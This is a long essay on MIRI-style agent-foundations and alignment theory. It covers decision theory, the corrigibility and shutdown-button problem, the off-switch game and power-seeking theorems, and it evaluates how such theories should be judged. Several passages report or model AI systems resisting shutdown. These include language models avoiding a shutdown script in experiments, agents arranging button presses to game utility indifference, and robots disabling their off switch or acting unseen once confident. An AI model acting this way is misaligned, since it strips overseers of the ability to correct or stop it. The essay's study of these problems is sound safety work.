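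### Objections and replies

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, published his objections in 2018. In one of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child, even though he already exists whatever he chooses. A man who followed causal decision theory would not have the child and would avoid the misery.

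William MacAskill gave a more dramatic example in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases puts a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicts that you will take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb.

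Defenders reply that one should judge the policy rather than the single case. An agent who always takes the left box saves $100 almost every time, and meets a bomb only when the predictor errs. Somebody choosing a policy in advance would prefer this one unless they valued their life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill's point was that the person in front of the bomb is no longer choosing in advance. Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate acts or kinds of agent, a disagreement the formalism makes easy to see but cannot resolve.

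MacAskill's other objection seems harder to answer. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly where ours would not. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or it may be computing the same sums in a country where the minus sign means "positive". The machine's internal workings don't determine which function it computes, yet functional decision theory requires a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but it still lacks a definition of computing the same function.

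Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, was one of the ideas behind functional decision theory. In a 2023 post, Dai argued that this line of work had made decision theory look more puzzling, and that MIRI had been wrong to present it as a clear advance. Dai was no longer sure the approach was on the right track.

In one of Dai's puzzles, 90% of people follow functional decision theory and 10% follow causal decision theory, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma above. The followers of functional decision theory do best to cooperate, since otherwise nearly everyone would defect, and they average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The followers of causal decision theory defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had recommended functional decision theory largely because its followers end up richer, but here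 they average $1,000 less.

Dai's judgement is compatible with some reduction in confusion. People who have read this literature no longer assume that a correlation must be either causal or irrelevant. But the theory fails the test of problem dissolution, because it replaces the old puzzle with a question about impossible outputs that is at least as hard.

### A machine that accepts correction

In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published *Corrigibility*, which introduced the term for an AI system's willingness to accept correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

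Most of the paper is about a simpler problem, a system with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises what the four researchers wanted from it:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not prevent people from pressing the button.
- It does not cause them to press it.
- It makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

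Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 to the system. If shutting down is worth 0, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, it has a reason to get someone to press the button. Armstrong had suggested in 2010 making the two values equal, an idea known as utility indifference. After a press, the system receives a correction that raises or lowers its expected utility to what it would have expected without the press.

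With this correction, the value that the system assigns to any plan is

*E*[*U* | nobody presses the button],

where *U* measures success at its normal goal. The probability of a press has dropped out, which was the purpose. But this formula has two bad consequences.

First, the system plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to the agents it builds. *Human Control* (2023) proved that utility indifference secures a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions if several conditions hold, and gave an example in which it fails.

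The second, stranger consequence is that a system may put effort into causing button presses that do nothing to improve its results. Suppose a farming system's harvest is worth 10 in a good year and 2 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If presses are unrelated to the weather, the average harvest in years without a press is 6. But if the system arranges for someone to press the button in every bad year, the only years without a press are good ones, and the average rises to 10.

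*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined another, naive version that calculates the correction only once the system reaches a situation where people can press the button. A system built this way may avoid such situations or turn itself into an agent without a button.

### Whether a clear failure helps

Soares and his co-authors said they had no solution, but their formalism did correct a specific mistake. People who suggest making an AI system indifferent to its off switch are likely to assume that an indifferent system will cooperate. The formula above shows why that is wrong, and anyone who knows some probability can check it. The first paper therefore already contained a modest case of problem dissolution.

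The four researchers showed that particular proposals fail, not that every proposal must, so others reasonably kept trying. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presented a design that meets six requirements of this kind under stated conditions. A later version added that the requirements "sometimes cover less than we would ideally like", because an agent that provably satisfies all six may still lobby people for other reasons. The theorems were correct, but the definition of corrigibility left out some of what people meant by the word.

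Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, came closer to a limit result in 2024. According to Thorstad, Thornley's theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will try to cause a press if its preference is the opposite.

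The theorem also suggests a possible solution, which is to build an agent with no preference in either direction. Ordinary indifference cannot achieve this in every case. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 5. It prefers 6 coins to 5, so it must also prefer a long run with 6 coins to the short run, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

Thornley proposed incomplete preferences instead. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year. Similarly, Thornley's agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. They prefer 6 coins to 5 in a long run, but have no preference between any long run and any short one. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every outcome a number. Two outcomes with no preference between them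 would need equal numbers, and then any improvement to one would make it preferred. Soares and his co-authors had excluded this option by assuming that the agent maximises a utility function.

### Tests and objections, 2025–2026

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the game's length, which is highest when every length is equally likely. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long the game lasts. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

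Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley has argued that such agents need not act at random in practice, since they can pursue their goal within each possible length and ignore how their actions affect the length. But an agent that will not work to stay switched on must sometimes lose what it could have gained by staying on.

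Thorstad also doubts that much about catastrophes follows from the theorem. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI system that is asked to shut down learns that somebody thinks continuing would be harmful, and if it cares about people, it may then prefer to stop. The off-switch game of 2017 formalises a similar idea. Thorstad's objection is fair against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it is less persuasive against Thornley's design, which is for cases where the developers have failed to make the system care enough.

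Experiments partly support both sides. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three leading models from 2025 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With instructions to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions included how to comply. The 2015 argument implied that a system with an unfinished task might resist shutdown, but it gave no reason to expect that the wording of the instructions would matter so much.

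*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a different design that converts an existing goal into a corrigible one. The design meets four of the five requirements for the button, and an extension deals with the creation of new agents. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, suggest keeping Thornley's method in reserve in case resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. So people outside MIRI are still working on the 2015 problem, but they have mostly reused its list of requirements rather than its mathematics.

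### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had largely left this research by then. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new projects that involved more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations, which had continued on a smaller scale.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to their warnings than expected. In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time.

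That judgement is about timing and leaves open whether the theories are any good. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers were polled on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median answer was in nine years. The first real reuse of computability, information theory, game theory and causal graphs took 8 to 26 years. On those figures, a theory published in 2016 could be developing as well as Nash's did and still be too late to help.

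## How alignment researchers have argued about judging their theories, 2016–2026

Researchers have argued since at least 2016 about how anyone could tell whether MIRI's theories, and others like them, are any good.

### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was deciding how much to give MIRI and found its research unusually hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) and four of the funder's technical advisers assessed the four that had been written up. The fifth, an early version of logical induction, had not been, so MIRI presented it in person to one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, and to Daniel Dewey, who worked on the funder's AI grants. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole.

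The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave it $500,000. Its staff were unsure of their verdict because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

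Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the full reviews. One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that checks proofs about later versions of itself. Gödel's theorems prevent a program from simply proving that everything it can prove is true, so it cannot easily justify relying on the proofs of an equally powerful successor. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that avoids this problem for any fixed number of successors, but it requires one extra assumption about very large sets for each.

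An outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so thought a problem about proofs would probably never arise.

Reviewers also disagreed about how difficult another paper's results were to derive. The paper was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and listed several gaps in the published proof.

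The third paper described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that the probabilities become consistent in the long run. An outside reviewer asked why these properties were the right ones to want, and pointed out that someone who stopped the calculation early would not know how far off the answer was. An adviser added that a system could meet the definition while assigning certainty to a statement it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct that assignment.

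The same adviser gave an example of more promising research. Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems with rewards, tends to overestimate how much reward an action will bring. Researchers noticed this and devised a corrected version, double Q-learning, which performed better.

### What MIRI had predicted

Nate Soares had forecast the reviews before anyone wrote them. He published the forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). These were his probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

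| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that checks its successors | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Predicting slow computations | 35% | 57% | 8% |

Soares's predictions were about right for the last two papers, which did not impress anyone much, but he had given only a 10% chance that the first would receive the praise it did. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on slow computations incorrect. He accepted that its proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

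MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the lukewarm reviews were hardly evidence. Suppose the chance of a lukewarm review is 60% if there was real progress and 60% if there was none. Someone who starts with even odds on progress should still have even odds after reading the review. But a research group that expects the same reception either way needs some other way to tell whether it has made progress.

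In an email that Soares published with the forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that progress mostly looks like conceptual clarity. He wrote that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an AI system indifferent to its off switch had failed completely, but that anyone who understood why would not make the same mistake. He expected the ideas that eventually mattered to have simple cores that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have found themselves.

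The history of computability gives this point some support, since the proof that the halting problem is undecidable takes only a few lines. The point is a fair reply to the reviewers who found the results too easy, but not to the one who asked why the definition had the right properties, which is the more important question.

Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that estimated that a graduate student would need a day or two, and said that neither paper on mathematical uncertainty was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the conflict between the simplest way to make probabilities consistent and the simplest way to learn patterns such as the frequency of sevens in π. Work on that conflict led to logical induction, which MIRI published the same month as his reply. The reviewers had therefore judged two of its ingredients separately, just before seeing what they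 were for. In 2017 the funder gave MIRI another $3.75 million, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

### Dewey's 10%

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) gave about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for alternatives, above all training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

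One of Dewey's reasons was the lack of precedent. MIRI wanted to derive a complete description of good reasoning from axioms, but Dewey knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. The closest existing example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he thought inspiring researchers was a much weaker justification than the one MIRI was giving.

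His other reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, but some of the same researchers had taken up its ideas about corrigibility, so style could not fully explain their lack of support.

Dewey offered a counterexample to his own argument from the lack of advocates. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, yet few philosophers advocated it either. He based this view partly on the absence of good objections, but Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill later criticized the theory, so the counterexample is now weaker. The lack of precedent still seems a better argument than the lack of advocates, because Nash's equilibrium also had few advocates among economists for more than two decades.

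Soares replied that small early mistakes in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result. Soares cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of the useful basic theory he hoped for. This list of famous successes leaves out theories that looked similar but produced nothing useful.

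Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach, the basis for Dewey's favoured alternative, looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that he was already writing code for it, which made it easier to criticise. Being easier to criticise helps outsiders judge a theory, even if the theory turns out to be wrong.

### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 whether rationality is more like momentum or biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

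Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that rationality is like momentum. A realist finds it natural to think that an ideal decision theory exists, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even in someone who never suffers from them. Ngo doubted realism because human brains and neural networks both look messy, and he said his doubt was closely tied to his scepticism about agent foundations.

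Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that he did not disagree on this point, since he did not think there was a true rationality or a true decision theory out in the world. He did the research because he was still confused about what people use those words to describe, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while everyone remained so confused.

The comparison with fitness also leaves room for a useful theory of agents. Biologists cannot calculate a snake's fitness from its anatomy, but the hawk-dove model doesn't require them to, because it assumes how each outcome changes an animal's number of offspring. A theory of agents might likewise correct a mistake about AI systems in general without predicting what any particular system will do.

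In 2020 Ngo endorsed a better statement of the disagreement, which is over how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. The answer may vary by theorem. The halting theorem applies to every computer program, however limited, whereas logical induction's guarantees are about long-run behavior.

By 2025 Ngo had come to endorse something very close to the realism he had criticised, and he thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

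### Definitions with a job to do

Along with his list of the symptoms of confusion, Adam Shimi argued in 2021 that the best definition of a concept is the one that serves the purpose people have for clarifying it. They always have one, even if it is only curiosity, so they don't need to find the concept's essence. This makes Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness easier to check, because a reader can ask immediately whether the definition helps with the task it was made for.

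Shimi also described two traps, both of which he knew from experience. In the first, a researcher tired of vague discussion rushes to write down a formula and then studies the formula instead of the concept. He had done this himself with "goal-directedness", the property of acting as if pursuing a goal. He had published an argument that he didn't need to consider applications, but later decided it was wrong.

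The second trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, such as elegance, generality or the use of advanced tools. Shimi thought most good definitions in alignment needed only basic objects such as graphs and probabilities. A definition that covers every conceivable space is no improvement if only ordinary space comes up. He aimed this advice at people with mathematical training, and told philosophers and social scientists to formalise more.

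John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had pointed out the fault in Shimi's formula, later wrote his own warning that there is no reason to expect an ad hoc definition to behave properly in a new case. He advised working through at least three uses of a concept that feel as different as possible, then looking for one definition that serves them all. He compared this to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places.

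### True Names

Wentworth set a more demanding standard in 2022. He used "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that still fits its concept when someone optimises hard for it. This matters in alignment because an AI system that pursues a measurable target will find the cases where the target differs from the intention.

Information is the standard example. Suppose engineers want a device whose hum reveals nothing about the data inside it, and use a program to search for the design with the lowest correlation between the hum and the data. Let the data *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the loudness of the hum be *Y* = *X*². Correlation is zero when the average of *XY* equals the product of the averages of *X* and *Y*. Here *XY* = *X*³, and both *X*³ and *X* average (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so the correlation is zero. The search could therefore stop at this design with a perfect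 score.

But anyone listening for the hum learns whether *X* is zero. Before listening, they have log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. If the device is silent, they know *X* exactly. If it hums, which happens two thirds of the time, they still have one bit of uncertainty about the sign. Their average remaining uncertainty is about 0.67 bits, so the mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much information gets through, is about 0.92 bits. Mutual information is zero only when *X* and *Y* are independent, so a design that scores zero leaks nothing about *X*.

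One objection is that nobody can measure or achieve exactly zero leakage. Any finite set of recordings is compatible with a tiny leak, and real devices always leak a little. One reasonable reply is that engineers can sometimes prove on paper that a design leaks nothing, as Shannon did for ciphers with a long enough random key. Another is that an eavesdropper can gain only a limited amount from a small leak. In John Kelly's betting problem, a tip that carries 0.01 bits adds at most 0.01 doublings per bet to the growth of the gambler's money.

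However, the second reply covers only averages. A device might broadcast its entire 128-bit password once in every thousand uses and otherwise stay silent. If each use has a fresh random password, the mutual information is only 0.128 bits per use, far less than in the example above, but the rare leak could be disastrous. Mutual information can also be too strict a measure. Everyday encryption uses a short key for long messages, so the encrypted text contains a lot of information about the message in Shannon's sense, although no known method can extract it in a reasonable time.

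Mutual information is therefore an excellent definition of how much one variable reveals about another, but not of how much harm a leak will do. An AI system told to minimise it could still produce a bad device. This supports Shimi's view that a definition is only right for a purpose. It also means that a True Name is hard to recognise when someone first proposes it, because a definition that survives one kind of pressure may fail under another.

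### Four arguments with four standards

Many of these disputes come from people using different standards without saying so. In 2022 Issa Rice and David Manheim sorted the case for MIRI's kind of research into four arguments, and each one implies a different measure of success:

- **Incidental utility.** The work will have useful by-products even if nobody applies the theories directly. It succeeds if people elsewhere use its ideas, as Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues did when they adapted logical induction's betting method to decisions.
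- **Deconfusion.** The work will help people think clearly about advanced AI. It succeeds if they stop making some identifiable mistake, such as expecting an AI system that is indifferent to its off switch to keep the switch working.
- **Precise specification.** The work will produce an exact description of a safe agent for engineers to build or approximate. It succeeds only if the approximation keeps the guarantees.
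- **Prediction.** The work will help people foresee how advanced AI systems behave. It succeeds if the forecasts come true.

The reviewers who complained in 2016 that an algorithm was impossibly slow were judging it as a specification. Soares replied that MIRI wanted to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not find practical algorithms, so he was applying the standard for deconfusion. Dewey mostly looked for specifications and predictions. All of them could have been right by their own standards. Logical induction does poorly as a specification and as a source of predictions, but better when judged by its by-products. It does best as a correction to the assumption that a rational reasoner must already know every consequence of its beliefs.

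The danger of having four arguments is that a defender can promise a specification when asking for support, then fall back on deconfusion if they do not produce one. Some critics within the field think that words such as "deconfusion" and "pre-paradigmatic" mainly protect theories from being proved wrong. The simplest safeguard is for researchers to state in advance which standard they expect a piece of work to meet.

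### Whether experiments matter

The disagreement about prediction sharpened in August 2025, when Alex Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work on agent foundations. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He thinks that powerful agents do not exist yet, that building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and that current AI models do not display what he wants to understand.

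Altair's main comparison was with computability. People worked out much of that theory before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. He argued that researchers already have enough experience of agents, as Turing had of calculation, but lack an understanding of the information they have.

In reply to the post, an anonymous critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number look just as elegant but do not, and only observation can separate them. The critic added that scientists often study things that may not exist yet, such as room-temperature superconductors, and that alignment researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to test their theories on, humans and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic found it hard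 to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous AI system, which will probably be messy too. The critic especially wanted to know which aspects of a mind are well described as an agent, and doubted that anyone could work this out by thought alone.

A commenter called aysja defended armchair theorizing, arguing that Einstein's relativity, Shannon's information theory and Turing's machines all began with thinking about principles. Aysja granted that most such attempts fail, but said that most experiments do too, and that a few successes can be valuable enough to justify the approach. The critic replied that scientists kept these theories because they later checked them against the world.

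Altair then narrowed his claim, explaining that he had not meant "experiments" to include all contact with reality. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world, and he intended to test his theory once he had one with strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one yet, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge until he has such a theory.

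Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but other commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem. This weakens the comparison. Turing knew from Hilbert's problem what his definition had to accomplish, and logicians could recognise the answer, but Altair has no problem that everyone in his field would accept as the test of a definition of "agent".

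Mateusz Bagiński questioned whether computability was the right comparison. Agents may be more like the subjects of complex-systems research, where theorists often learn what to explain from observation. For example, biologists measured animals' energy use and found that larger animals use less per kilogram, in a regular pattern called Kleiber's law. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the pattern from the branching networks that carry resources through the body.

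Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory and asked for a single testable prediction about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth offered one based on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Wyeth had predicted that language models would forecast sequences generated in this way reasonably well without extra training, and an experiment suggested that they do.

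Wyeth called this evidence "very loose", which seems right, because someone who had never heard of Solomonoff induction might also expect a good general predictor to cope with many kinds of sequence. A stronger test would check for a particular error that this theory predicts and other accounts do not. Still, Wyeth made his prediction before seeing the result, and the result shows that experiments on current models can provide evidence about at least some of this theory.

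### The argument in 2026

Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, published a long retrospective on the field in August 2026. He described agent foundations as the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep new concepts. He also thought the 2016 assessment had relied on the wrong people. MIRI had understood the risks of AI long before most academics took them seriously. Ngo saw this as strong evidence of deep understanding, and thought it should have outweighed the academics' lack of interest.

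Dewey had called MIRI's record a very significant reason not to dismiss its research. It is unclear how much more weight the record should carry, because foreseeing that advanced AI could be dangerous is a different achievement from finding the right mathematics for it. MIRI's own leaders came to doubt that they would find that mathematics in time.

One reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. A defender of the research asked whether people would have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. People studying a subject that looks messy find it hard to tell whether it really is messy or they just don't understand it yet. But the comparison with Newton and Darwin shows only that a simple theory of agents is possible, and gives no reason to think that any existing one is correct.

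Another reader, who had come up with one of the field's early results on cooperation between programs, loved the work but saw little connection between it and aligning the AI systems that companies are building now. Ngo mostly praises the research for its aims. That is a weak standard, because René Thom was also aiming at deep new concepts when he developed catastrophe theory.

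## Theorems about deference, power and proxies, 2016–2026

Some of MIRI's critics wanted theories more closely connected to the AI systems people were building. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups worked on mathematical theories of this kind, many of them about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They asked when a machine should let people switch it off, whether machines with very different goals will all seek power, and what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. Mesa-optimisation, another idea from the same years, spread widely with hardly any mathematics.

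### The off-switch game

*Corrigibility* (2015) studied ways to make a machine indifferent to its shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), instead looked for conditions that give a machine a reason to keep the button working.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

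Suppose the action's value *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who always knows whether the action is good will allow it only when it is, so waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The theorem closely resembles the older result that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

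"The Off-Switch Game" also corrects a mistake in a popular argument that machines will resist shutdown. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." That gives a robot a reason to disable its off switch if it is certain that it should fetch the coffee. But if it is uncertain, it should treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that fetching the coffee is a bad idea.

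If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, each mistake lowers the payoff by 10, because she either blocks a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. So in this example the robot should defer only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would. If it were 99% sure the action was good, it should defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

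Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this consequence. They noted that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler. They also proved that a robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to defer to anyone who might choose wrongly. Designers could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the theory to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

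### A robot with the wrong model

These theorems assume that the robot correctly represents its uncertainty about what people value. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows what can happen when a programming error violates this assumption. In one example, a project is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

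The faulty robot prefers the project in either case, so no order from the human can change its decision. It may infer from a shutdown order that the project will turn out "badly", but it values that outcome even more. This happens 5% of the time, with an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the project can ever gain.

Carey compared this with a robot that has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can tell it to take the safe alternative, and can shut it down if it starts the project instead. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. The rule works even though the robot's values are wrong, unless the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the human can give the order.

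Another difficulty is that the robot may learn enough to stop deferring to the human. Suppose she errs 10% of the time. A robot that is 60% sure of an action should wait for her decision. But if it could disable the switch, study her past behaviour until it was 95% sure, and then act, it would do better than by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this possibility out of their model, where the human's decision was the only source of information, but mentioned it in their conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the problem of fully updated deference, because once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to listen to them.

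A machine with a sound model of human values will overrule people only when they are probably mistaken, which may be harmless. Carey's objection makes this much more worrying, because a machine whose hypotheses leave out the truth can become confident of something false, and that is when people most need an off switch.

Even a machine with the right goals may resist shutdown if it knows something that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studied this situation. For example, a robot may want to delete some old files because it knows a backup exists. If the human can't see the backup and the robot can't tell her about it, she will stop the deletion, so the robot serves her better by deleting the files without giving her the chance to stop it.

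The off-switch game belongs to a larger family called assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits separate groups with introducing them independently. It also describes AssistanceZero, the first method for solving such games that scales to large problems. The method helped effectively in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. This is a real application, but it concerns helpfulness and gives little evidence about whether the machine would accept being switched off.

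*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returned to that question and found a limit on what a machine can infer from watching someone. For example, a person making toast has to start with bread, while a person making a sandwich can start with bread or cheese. If a machine starts out treating toast and a sandwich as equally likely and sees the person take bread, it can be only two-thirds sure that they want toast. The paper's solution is for people to act partly as teachers and for machines to interpret them that way. Someone who wanted a sandwich and was trying to be clear would have started with cheese, so taking bread would mean toast.

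*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. It combines the older approach, which relies on uncertainty, with incomplete preferences of the kind Elliott Thornley proposed.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that the argument projects human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the disagreement into a question of how many reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

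They modelled the world as a finite set of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. The agent moves between states to get the largest total reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · *E*[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *E* averages over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

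If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives one random reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in forever, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random rewards.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork, with one end state on the left and two on the right. It will stay in whichever end state it picks, and it is patient enough to ignore rewards along the way. If the rewards of the three end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. If the left path led to shutdown and the right path to 1,000 end states, going left would be optimal with probability only 1/1,001.

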